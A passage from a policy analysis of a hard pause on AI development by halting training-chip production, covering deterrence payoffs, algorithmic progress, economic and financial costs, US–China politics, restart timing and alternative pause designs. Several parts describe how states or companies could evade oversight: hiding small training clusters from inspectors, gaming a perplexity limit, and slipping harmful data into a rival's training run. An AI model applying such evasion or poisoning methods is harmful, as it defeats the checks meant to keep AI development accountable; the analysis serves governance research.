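A halt helps much less when the rivals are close. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months by its own research alone. If computing power stopped growing, it would need about 5.1 months, which is still below the 6.9 that the agreement requires. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would require only about 3.5 months. It would then hold for a time but eventually fail if computing power kept growing, whereas a production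 halt could allow it to continue. Even with a halt, governments need an agreement that works on the first day.

The exact dates are not very reliable, because the payoffs are illustrative and the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario. The model also sets a modest goal for deterrence, since a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of succeeding at the minimum rate of discovery. A government that thinks one secret project could be catastrophic would want much more monitoring than the model requires. The main conclusion is more reliable than the numbers, since later violators will have an advantage in any model where more chips speed up research.

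### Better algorithms and the breakdown point

Better training methods also speed up research, and halting chip production wouldn't stop them. At the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024, they have the same effect as doubling the stock of chips every eight months, which is three quarters as fast as computing power originally grew in the model above. If better methods speed up research as much as extra chips do, the halt would make the agreement in the main example last about 26 months instead of 19.

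Better methods also shrink the cluster that an evader has to hide. Completing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in one year takes about 79,000 H100s. The table shows how many H100s the same result would take later if methods improve at Epoch's pace or at half that pace.

| Years after signing | H100s needed, halving every 8 months | H100s needed, halving every 16 months |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 79,000 | 79,000 |
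| 2 | 9,900 | 28,000 |
| 5 | 440 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 2 or 3 | 440 |

The figure of two or three chips is hardly credible, because a model that capable would probably not fit in their memory during training. But governments should take the five-year figures seriously, because a cluster of 440 H100s fits in a large room.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, a training run too small for governments to catch. Their limit for satellites gives a rough idea of one such point. A 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train at signing would take less than that after two years in the faster case and four in the slower one. Satellites could then no longer be the main defense, and inspectors would depend more on records, informants and the chip register.

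How fast methods would improve during a halt is therefore crucial, and the evidence is mixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most past efficiency gains came from a few changes that mainly help large models, while small models had gained much less. If future gains also depend on scale, freezing the stock of chips should slow them considerably. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 and estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. Research on that scale could continue almost anywhere. Both findings may be true, since an idea can come from a small experiment but show its value only in a large model. But approved models working as researchers could run a great many small experiments.

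Rules on research could slow this erosion. The agreement in *The Closing Window* would restrict work that increases general AI capabilities or improves distributed training. These rules would be much harder to enforce than a production halt, because an algorithm can be a few pages of text, and researchers who already know it can't be made to forget it.

Retiring old chips would also make hidden clusters easier to detect. While 40 million H100-equivalents remain in use, a missing cluster of 440 H100s is about one chip in every 90,000, too small a share for any register to detect. If governments had destroyed 99 percent of the stock, the same cluster would be about one in 900, and inspectors could count the remaining chips one by one. In a long pause, the phase-out becomes more important each year as methods improve, because smaller clusters can do the same training. *An International Agreement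 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a limit of 16 unmonitored H100s, but at Epoch's pace even that would be too high after about eight years, since 16 chips could by then do in a year what took 10²⁷ FLOP at signing.

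## Costs, agreement between states, and ending the halt

A phase-out that takes years has to outlast several elections, and the companies losing money will press to end it from the first day. Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, co-wrote the group's full report with a team of 26 researchers. He says governments can carry out a hard pause without trusting China or crashing the US economy.

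The design may spare other governments from having to take China's word, but they would still need its cooperation to find existing chips. Krueger writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of them, and that making new ones in secret would be extremely difficult. The remaining 0.1 percent would be 40,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. But SemiAnalysis estimates that nearly forty times that many have been smuggled into China, and inspectors are unlikely to find most of those without Beijing's help.

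The economic claim is easier to defend, at least in outline. Customers pay AI companies mostly for inference, which would continue, and fabs would have another kind of chip to make. The losses would fall mainly on companies that sell training hardware and on investors who have paid for growth that depends on better models. But those losses would be large, and some would occur well before the new chips were available.

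### Who loses money and who keeps earning

Nvidia has the most to lose from a halt. Its revenue was $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, about nine-tenths of it from data-center products, and most of its data-center chips can train models. Sales this year should be higher, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to make about $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026). Nvidia keeps roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after manufacturing costs because its customers have few alternatives. It could sell inference-only chips based on technology it licensed from Groq, but it would face more competitors in that market, and a hardwired chip costs much less to make.

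TSMC is less exposed, because AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of its $122 billion revenue in 2025. At that level, a halt would put at most about $24 billion a year at risk, and TSMC would also make many of the permitted chips. Memory makers could switch from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) back to ordinary memory. Micron's HBM sales were running at about $8 billion a year in mid-2025, less than a fifth of its revenue, while SK Hynix depends on HBM more heavily. ASML, which had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, would lose orders for as long as chipmakers postponed new fabs.

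Cloud and AI companies could keep selling inference, and at first they would have more to sell. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies can earn revenue by moving paused training capacity to inference. The example company in Larsen and Dean's plan uses 19 percent of its computing power to serve customers. If it used all of its computing power for this, it could serve about five times as many customers without buying more chips. It would also save money on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, compared with $2 billion for running its models.

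So much spare capacity would probably push prices down, which would help users but complicate the rest of the plan, because makers of inference-only chips would be entering a market already full of old chips that do the same job. Retiring the old chips would fix this, since every chip withdrawn creates demand for a replacement. The phase-out would therefore give the fabs steady work, though it costs chip owners more than any other part of the plan.

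The effect on the wider economy would be smaller than the full $700 billion. If half of that sum pays for chips and servers, a complete stop in orders would remove $350 billion a year in spending, equal to about 1 percent of US output. But factories in Asia make most of that equipment, and imports don't count toward US output, so the direct loss would be well below 1 percent. Builders and electricians would lose work if companies also stopped putting up data centers.

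### Loans for data centers without chips

The debt that finances data centers is a more serious danger. *After the AI Bubble Bursts* (Eichengreen, 2026) examines who would lose money if AI revenue fell short of expectations. The article isn't about a pause, but a halt could cause such a shortfall. Data centers cost more to build than their owners can pay out of current cash flow, so private credit funds lend them much of the money. Pension funds, insurers and university endowments supply most of the funds' capital. Commercial banks also lend to the funds, with the funds' own loans as security, so they could lose money even if they never dealt directly with an AI company.

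Lenders also divide data-center loans into slices with different levels of risk and sell them on, much as they did with mortgages before 2008. Eichengreen warns that too little is known about who holds the middle slices. A fall in technology shares would reduce consumer spending, but it worries him less because banks and insurers own few of those shares.

More than 3,000 data centers are planned or under construction in the United States, according to *After the AI Crash*. Processor fabs might need a year or more to produce inference-only chips in volume. If the halt began before those chips were ready, the owners of many new data centers would have no chips to install and no income to repay their lenders. Existing chips would become scarcer and might hold their value as collateral for loans, but only until governments announced when owners had to give them up.

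Governments could avoid much of this by having permitted designs ready before the halt. But they would have to prepare publicly for a year, and AI companies could use that year to stockpile training chips. Treating every chip made after the signing date as banned would discourage stockpiling, but the shock to lenders would come sooner. This conflict between financial stability and an effective halt is probably the biggest weakness in the claim that the plan would not tank the economy.

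### A model of the stock market under a pause

A private investor with large holdings in AI shares has published a model of how a pause would affect those shares. In the central case, the S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent at once, a loss of $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. For comparison, the index fell about 25 percent in 2022 and 34 percent in early 2020.

| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
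|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chip companies | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Rest of the index | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |

In the model, an international agency enforces a two-year pause starting in 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI improves at a fifth of the pace it would without the pause. The author assumes that annual economic growth would otherwise climb gradually to 30 percent by 2040, and that markets and voters will be surprised, mainly in 2027, by how powerful AI is. Much of the loss is therefore value that share prices don't yet reflect. The loss would be smaller if investors never came to expect such growth.

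The author warns that the numbers depend on some fairly arbitrary assumptions, some of which will prove wrong. The index falls 18.9 percent if AI is less central to growth and depends less on new training runs, and 35.9 percent if growth depends heavily on AI and AI depends heavily on new training runs. The length of the pause makes little difference, with a fall of 27.5 percent for one year and 29.6 percent for four. This is probably partly because the author expects regulation to hold AI to half its unrestricted progress after the pause, however long it lasts.

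The figure for chip companies may understate their losses under a hard pause, because the model restricts large data centers but doesn't ban making the chips. A ten-year halt is also well outside the range the model's author tested. But the model puts interest rates in 2029 at about 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without AI regulation, and the lower rates would help home buyers and most other companies. Eichengreen also considers data-center investment a major cause of rising US interest rates. The model's author expects the losses to create moderate political pressure to weaken a pause. The pressure could well be stronger, because after a year only the companies outside AI, about half of the index by value, have nearly recovered.

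### Would a freeze protect the largest AI companies?

Some critics suspect that the leading AI companies want a slowdown to protect their position. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked in September whether the companies' call was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. In June a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai pointed to the timing of Anthropic's call for a pause and its share listing. The suspicion is reasonable, because a halt would affect competition even if nobody intended it to. But neither point shows that the companies are insincere, and a hard pause goes further than anything their leaders have requested.

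Under a hard pause, new companies could not buy training hardware. A handful of American companies own most of the existing stock, and those chips would become more valuable as long as their owners could still use them. These companies would also have the best approved models. If treaty inspectors approved only a few models for hardwired chips, each approval would in effect be a license to operate in a protected market.

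Retiring old chips, however, would take away the incumbents' main advantage over newcomers. Companies could also catch up more easily if the frontier stood still, so more of them might offer models of similar quality, and competition would bring prices down. *AI breakout time* describes two ways to freeze development. Each company could stop at its current level, which would preserve the ranking, or laggards could continue until they reached the leader's level. The second option would slowly close the gaps between companies, but it would require inspectors to permit some training and judge when a laggard had caught up.

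Approving open models would help too, since any manufacturer could then put them into chips without a license from their developer. Governments could also require developers of closed models to license them at regulated prices. But whatever the licensing rules, a newcomer still couldn't overtake existing developers with a better model during the halt.

### The governments that would have to agree

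Six governments matter most. The table lists what each controls and what it would give up.

| Government | What it controls | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most AI chip designs, design software, Micron's memory, some fabs | Growth of its largest companies and its lead over China |
| Taiwan | TSMC's main fabs and most advanced packaging | Part of its importance to its allies |
| South Korea | HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung, Samsung's fabs | HBM profits |
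| Netherlands | ASML's EUV machines | Orders for new machines |
| Japan | Much of the supply of wafers and specialized chemicals | Some sales to advanced fabs |
| China | A separate supply chain and the chips inside its borders | The chance to catch up through its own production |

The United States has more influence than its one row in the table suggests. Its export rules already cover many chips made abroad with American software or equipment, and American pressure helped persuade the Dutch to withhold EUV machines from China. The United States could probably bring the other four suppliers into an agreement it wanted. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that some new US plants have begun production with help from public subsidies. As those plants grow, a halt in Taiwan alone will stop a smaller share of chip production.

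Taiwan's participation raises a legal difficulty, because Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. A chip agency could inspect Taiwan's plants without such a treaty, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has done for decades with Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan isn't a member of that agency, and the inspections take place under arrangements that also involve the United States. Taiwan might ask for firmer security guarantees in return for taking part, since its chip industry gives other countries a reason to defend it. Beijing would object to those guarantees even more strongly.

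### Washington and Beijing

President Trump's rejection of a slowdown still appears to be American policy, and his administration loosened some chip export controls in January. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* draws on an article in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued that much of chip policy depends on whether AI progress will speed up toward superintelligence or level off. A government's view of a hard pause largely depends on its answer to the same question, because halting production would be expensive and prevent little if progress is about to level off.

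The administration has nevertheless shown that it will act against leading American AI companies. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Restricting a few models for three weeks, however, costs far less than closing production lines for years.

Pressure is also growing in Congress and among voters. Krueger points to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, which would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. In November, voters voted against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers. An AP-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and only 8 percent too slowly.

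Krueger reads the midterms as a demand for a pause on AI itself. The ballot measures are weak evidence for that, because people can vote against a data center over noise or electricity bills. A hard pause might disappoint those voters, since companies would need data centers for the new inference chips. The polls on a pause that Krueger cites are better evidence, though few respondents can have been thinking of a halt to chip production.

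China's government has dismissed the American calls for a slowdown. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Any treaty would have to address that concern. Salib wants the United States to push China toward a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. The threat might add pressure, but China can also restrict trade. It controls most rare-earth refining and used that control against the United States in 2025.

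A freeze that let China catch up to the American level first might appeal to Beijing more than threats would. The United States would also lose less time than one might expect. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. American leaders would find such a freeze hard to defend at home, since they would be giving up a lead that the president has made a national goal.

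IFP recommends smaller steps, with the US government using its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways of verifying limits. Even these steps may go slowly. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an AI slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Unlike AI chips, warheads did not earn anyone $216 billion a year, and governments had no commercial interest in making more of them.

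### The company heads

Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed Amodei's September call, according to Parekh, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. At a conference that month, Huang advised people to "run as fast as you can," according to a Guardian report cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). This split fits the companies' interests fairly well, since AI developers would still have models to sell during a slowdown, while a production halt would take away most of what Nvidia sells now.

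Amodei does not support a pause by the United States alone. In an essay published on November 30, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A week later, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) reported a more conditional position. Amodei said that the United States should pause only if China does too, and that the chances of this are very low but "we should try."

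A hard pause that includes China's fabs would meet the condition but would not answer the rest of the essay, since someone who thinks companies can build powerful AI safely has little reason to stop them for a decade. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei about both the risk and the order of events. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Starting with a production halt would make this signal expensive and easy to see, but it would give up some bargaining power before China had promised anything.

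### The incentive to defect

Two governments might both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each would most like to advance alone while the other waits. If advancing alone scores 4, a joint pause 3, a joint race 2, and waiting while the other advances 1, each government scores one point more by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and score 2, although a joint pause would have given each of them 3. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this pressure.

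The calculation changes if the rival can respond before the cheating pays off. A cheat who meets such a response ends up in a race and scores 2, not 4. If the probability of a timely response is *p*, the expected score from cheating is

2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*

Keeping the agreement scores 3, so it is the better choice whenever *p*, the chance of discovery, is above one half. If a secret training run lasts three months and the chance of discovery is 5 percent each month, *p* is 0.14 and cheating scores 3.7. Over a three-year project, *p* rises to 0.84 and cheating scores 2.3. A promise not to train is therefore least stable when a cheat can finish quickly, as a government that already has the chips can.

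Restarting a known factory is a much slower way to cheat. Inspectors would notice within days if the operator expelled them or began printing a banned design. The first finished chips would take about four months, and training a model on them months more. The rival would have most of a year to respond, so *p* is close to 1.

The rival could also restart its own lines. If it did so two weeks later, the cheating state would have a head start of two weeks of production. At the growth rates used for the existing stock, the world's factories make about 8 million H100-equivalents a quarter in late 2026. Two weeks of that output is 1.3 million, or 3 percent of the stock, and no single country could make that many in two weeks. Huawei's planned output for this year is about a fiftieth of the world's.

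Outside China, a government that wanted to break the agreement would also need other governments to join it, and any of them could refuse. Taiwan makes processors but depends on South Korea for most of its HBM and on the Netherlands for parts to keep its EUV machines running. The United States designs the chips but can't yet make nearly enough of them. China has its own supply chain and could restart alone, but it would start with much lower output, so Beijing would probably fear an American-led restart more than Washington would fear a Chinese one.

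Fear can break an agreement even when neither side wants to cheat. A government that expects its rival to move first may restart to avoid being left behind. Early warning reduces this risk because neither side needs to act on a rumor. The scores above also apply only if both governments prefer a joint pause. If one of them thinks it would win a race safely, it will prefer racing to pausing, and inspection can't change that preference.

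A production halt is harder to sustain in domestic politics than a training ban. A training ban mainly hurts AI developers, who can still sell their existing models. A production halt also hurts chip companies, their workers and shareholders, and the regions where they operate, and the companies' results show its cost every quarter. These groups are few and well organized, while the people the halt protects may never know whether it prevented anything, so support could weaken fastest when the halt is working.

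### When to end it

Proposals for ending a pause differ on whether to fix a date. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as *Agreements Have a Clock* describes it, has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Krueger wants an indefinite moratorium. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which opposes developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable.

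A fixed end date helps investors, who could calculate how long a hardwired chip or a converted factory would earn money. But the date arrives whether or not researchers have solved the safety problem, and companies would start preparing for it years in advance. A scientific condition fits the purpose of the pause better, but someone has to decide when it has been met. If every party must approve a restart, a government that likes its position relative to other countries under the halt can prolong it forever, while the United States and China are both unlikely to sign an agreement that lets a majority decide.

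Failure of the talks would be another reason to resume. Lifland thinks that if China seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States should restart as slowly as it can without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. A treaty could also let any party leave after giving notice, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with three months' notice. If a chip treaty had the same rule and banned starting wafers during the notice period, the other parties would have time to prepare their own factories and nobody would gain much by leaving first.

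Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that stopping AI and then resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder. This could happen if the safety work done during the pause doesn't apply to the next model. Researchers can study existing models on existing chips, but they can't observe the failures of a much stronger model that nobody has trained. A safety method might pass every test during a five-year pause and fail on the first new model. This is a good reason to resume with a small increase in capability and further tests. It is a weaker reason not to pause, because companies that keep going also train each new model before they know how it will fail.

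### How long production would take to restart

If governments kept the lines idle but intact, the first chips could appear about four months after the halt ended. Reinstalling and testing packaging machines stored abroad would probably extend that to between six months and a year. If companies had scrapped or converted the lines, restarting production could take several years. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, even with experienced engineers and a process it already used in Taiwan.

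Skilled workers may be harder to replace than machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* stresses that advanced fabs depend on specialized know-how to fine-tune production so that each wafer yields enough working chips. The United States stopped making plutonium cores for nuclear weapons in quantity in 1989 and is still rebuilding that ability. Chipmakers would be in a better position because processor fabs would keep making phone chips and inference-only chips throughout the pause. Expertise in HBM and advanced packaging is more vulnerable, especially if the permitted designs use neither.

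Being able to restart production quickly lowers the cost of the halt, but it also lets a state that breaks the agreement resume production quickly, so governments would have to choose one restart speed with both effects in mind. For a two-year pause, they might reasonably keep the production lines ready. Over a ten-year pause, the chip designs and masks would become outdated anyway, so less would be lost by dismantling the lines.

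### Would capability jump?

Critics of pauses warn that AI development will surge when a pause ends, as developers apply everything they held back. If governments banned training but let factories run, new hardware would cause much of that surge. At recent growth rates, a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents would reach about 250 million in two years, and developers could use all of it for training on the day the ban ended. A production halt would largely prevent this. Even if factories immediately resumed their old output of 8 million a quarter, they would need more than a year to double the stock.

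Better training methods would still cause a jump, and developers could apply them to old chips immediately. The table shows how much more a given amount of computation could accomplish at the end of the pause if methods improve at the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024 or at half that pace.

| Length of pause | Gain at Epoch's pace | Gain at half that pace |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 years | 8 times | 2.8 times |
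| 5 years | 181 times | 13 times |

After five years, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP could therefore have the effect of one between 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the start of the halt. The higher figure assumes that researchers discover as much without large experiments as they did with them, which is unlikely. Even the lower figure would be a bigger step than developers normally take between models. New hardware would later add to this step, because chipmakers would keep improving their processes while making inference-only chips. If these improvements raised training performance per dollar by 30 percent a year, the first training chips made after a five-year halt would provide 3.7 times as much performance per dollar as the last ones made before it.

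Retiring the old chips would delay the jump but not prevent it. Developers would have no training hardware on the day of the restart and would have to wait for new production. But if production resumed at its old rate, the chips made in the first quarter could together complete a 10²⁸ FLOP run in 35 days.

The size of the jump therefore depends mostly on how quickly governments let production grow. They could start at 5 percent of the old output, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, and let it double every nine months. Production would then take a little over three years to return to its former level, and evaluators could examine each generation of models before developers had the hardware for the next. The agreement would also have to specify who gets the first 400,000 chips. Governments would be wise to settle that at signing, because by the end of the pause every government and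 company would know which rule favored it.

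## Comparing a production halt with other ways to pause

A production halt is slow to start and undo because it works through factories. Governments could also pause AI by limiting training runs, AI companies or finished models, and most of those limits can begin and end much faster. Leicht expects governments to try something like this soon, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

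### Five alternatives

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are low. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times the upper limit in 2024, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much as the limit allows. A developer with 1,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in a month.

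To enforce the limits, police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones and check whether monitored chips were training models or only running them. The draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, and it relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. The research ban matters because better training methods weaken any fixed limit. At the pace of improvement Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years after signing would accomplish what takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing, about a third of the computation used to train Grok 4. A council led by the United States and China could lower the limits, but only if both countries agreed.

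The AI Futures Project's Plan A is less restrictive at first than a hard pause. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that relies on audited data centers, but development continues until they pause in 2035. Semafor emphasizes that existing AI would keep driving economic growth during the pause, provided that companies build more data-center capacity, so factories would have to keep making chips of some kind. Semafor also finds Plan A's methods for catching cheats far-fetched and compares its picture of cooperating world leaders to a fairy tale, a criticism that applies at least as well to a hard pause.

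AI Frontiers proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have access to offices and data centers, question employees, and read but not change internal messages, code and computer-use records. Most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring equipment is already in place. With this access, inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules, such as how long AI agents may work alone or which skills a company may improve after a model's first stage of training.

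Inspectors would look for projects outside the companies by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power that companies declare. Chip smuggling into China suggests that many chips would be unaccounted for. AI Frontiers also argues that the companies would lose little secrecy because foreign governments can already steal their work, but this probably understates the loss. Full access to a rival's code would close most of the gap between the two countries, and a pause is harder to keep between close rivals.

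A government can also act alone, by ordering its AI companies to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues suggest this as a stopgap the United States could impose with essentially no preparation. Any chip that wasn't serving customers would sit idle, so nobody could train a frontier model. A company might get a friendly customer to generate training data and send it back, or save its customers' conversations for later training. The proposal would ban both, and auditors with the access of a senior employee would check that the outside work was real. A milder version reserves 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of that research, so they would gain little by disguising capabilities work as safety research.

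The newest proposal would limit how well a model may predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The main measure would be perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity.

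In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a company could cheat on such a limit. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but it may be unclear whether a new way of splitting text into tokens counts as cheating. A more serious weakness is that the limit doesn't cover reinforcement learning and other later training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for such training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI.

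### The same tests for each

The table compares the five alternatives with a hard pause. Many entries are estimates, especially those on how long a measure would hold.

| Measure | What inspectors must watch | When it slows training | How long it might hold | AI use that survives | Time to reverse it | If a large state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pause | Chip factories, then existing chips | Gradually, over years | A decade, if the old chips go | Approved models, in growing supply | Months to years | China adds chips slowly; without the US it fails |
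| Treaty with FLOP limits | Most AI chips, and AI researchers | Once inspectors find the chips | Decades, if research limits work | Existing models and small new ones | Days | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Plan A | Large data centers | 2035 in the scenario | About five years | Existing models, used more widely | Days to weeks | No joint pause |
| Inspectors in AI companies | Staff, code, logs and computers | Within weeks | Years, while access lasts | Whatever the rules allow | Days | Export controls and sabotage |
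| All computing power on inference | How companies use their chips | Within days | Months | Existing models, probably cheaper | Hours | A rival catches up in about six months |
| Perplexity limit | New models and training code | At the next large training run | Months to a few years | Everything, including some improved models | Hours | A rival passes the limit |

Measures that act quickly are also easy to abandon. A president who can order companies to stop training can let them resume just as quickly, because they still have all their chips. *AI breakout time* attributes the collapse of the nuclear deal with Iran mainly to politics rather than to its design, and any of these measures could end the same way. A production halt has the advantage that a government that changes its mind must still wait for new chips to be made.

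The last column matters most for the measures that one country can take alone. The treaty draft estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If America and China paused together, it estimates that another country would catch up in a couple of years, unless the two enforced the pause worldwide. Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic limit would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and less to steal. That would add some time, but not the many years that Lifland thinks are needed to make the risk very small.

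If diplomacy fails, the treaty draft provides for sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting the other country's development. AI Frontiers mentions export controls and covert attacks, such as slipping harmful data into a rival's training run. Such attacks could start the kind of conflict that a pause should prevent. A hard pause would be impossible without the United States, but one without China would be incomplete and still useful, because Chinese factories make so few AI chips.

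### Krueger's case for targeting the chips

Krueger argues that governments can stop AI development because it is a multitrillion-dollar investment in physical devices, and they can stop people from making those devices. He thinks a moratorium on new data centers, which many voters backed in November, would not be enough. He also argues that replacing the chips answers the usual objection to a pause, that a rival would carry on in secret. The rival would have to hide a large number of old chips or make new ones without anyone noticing.

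An earlier blog post by Krueger, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, went further and proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. This would give owners of smuggled chips a reason to come forward, though a government running a secret project wouldn't sell. Paying $50,000 for each of 1.5 million H100s would cost $75 billion, about a tenth of what five American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

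The argument is strongest for new chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about international restraint, but still counts frontier AI's dependence on one very specific supply chain as a significant source of leverage. That leverage may not last. *The Closing Window* raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that someone finds a way to make AI chips without massive factories. It also says that governments would struggle to regain the ability to track production once they had lost it.

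Krueger also warns in the blog post that the plan becomes less effective with time, as more chips spread and openly available models improve. *We need a hardware moratorium now* adds that a halt becomes harder as more of the economy depends on AI spending. Both are good reasons to prepare early.

### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

At the DealBook Summit in November, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Companies could still sell inference and develop narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

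This is an exaggeration for today's largest training runs, because few buildings have enough power for that many chips. But if methods keep improving at the pace Epoch estimates, a cluster that fits in a large room would be enough in five years. Inspectors enforcing a training ban would then have to watch ordinary server rooms, and eventually perhaps private homes. Hodak's objection is therefore much stronger against a ten-year ban than against a one-year ban.

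A factory halt largely avoids this problem for new chips. Outside China, inspectors would cover about 30 processor fabs, packaging plants and HBM plants. They would examine chip designs and count wafers, and would have no reason to read anyone's messages. A government could abuse these powers to steal trade secrets or favor certain companies, but it would learn almost nothing about ordinary citizens.

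To find hidden chips that had already been sold, inspectors would search electricity records, pay informants and follow the careers of AI engineers. Krueger accepts in a blog post that governments might have to watch people who had worked in the industry, but denies that this would come anywhere near mass surveillance. That seems right as long as the search is limited to large clusters of data-center chips.

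About five RTX 5090 gaming cards can together do training arithmetic as fast as one H100. If a treaty classed those cards as training-capable, the search would extend to many more people, and the treaty's register would have to include private computers. Exempting cards already in people's homes is the better choice in the early years, because the slow connections between them make large training runs difficult. The exemption would become more dangerous as training methods improved.

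A factory halt doesn't prevent people from using approved models for AI research either. To stop that, someone would have to check what users ask the models to do, which would affect far more people than any search for chips. The institute behind the treaty draft concedes that its own plan could give some opportunities to authoritarian rulers, although it thinks the current course is riskier. Inspectors inside AI companies would learn a great deal, but mainly about the staff of a few firms.

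Retiring the old chips would reduce the need for surveillance over time, because there would be fewer chips to monitor. People who share Hodak's concern may therefore have good reason to prefer the Berkeley group's full plan to a training ban, even though it is more drastic. The search for undeclared chips would still be intrusive while it lasted.

### What a production halt needs beside it

Without limits on existing chips, a production halt would slow AI down but wouldn't pause it. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every nine months and better methods have the same effect as doubling it every eight. Together they double the effective computing power for training in

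1 / (1/9 + 1/8) ≈ 4.2 months

A halt removes the first term, so effective computing power would double every eight months. By this measure, progress would continue at a little over half its previous speed. Developers could start a new frontier run the day after the halt began.

The computing power that goes into more capable models depends on two quantities:

computing power for capabilities = share of the stock × size of the stock

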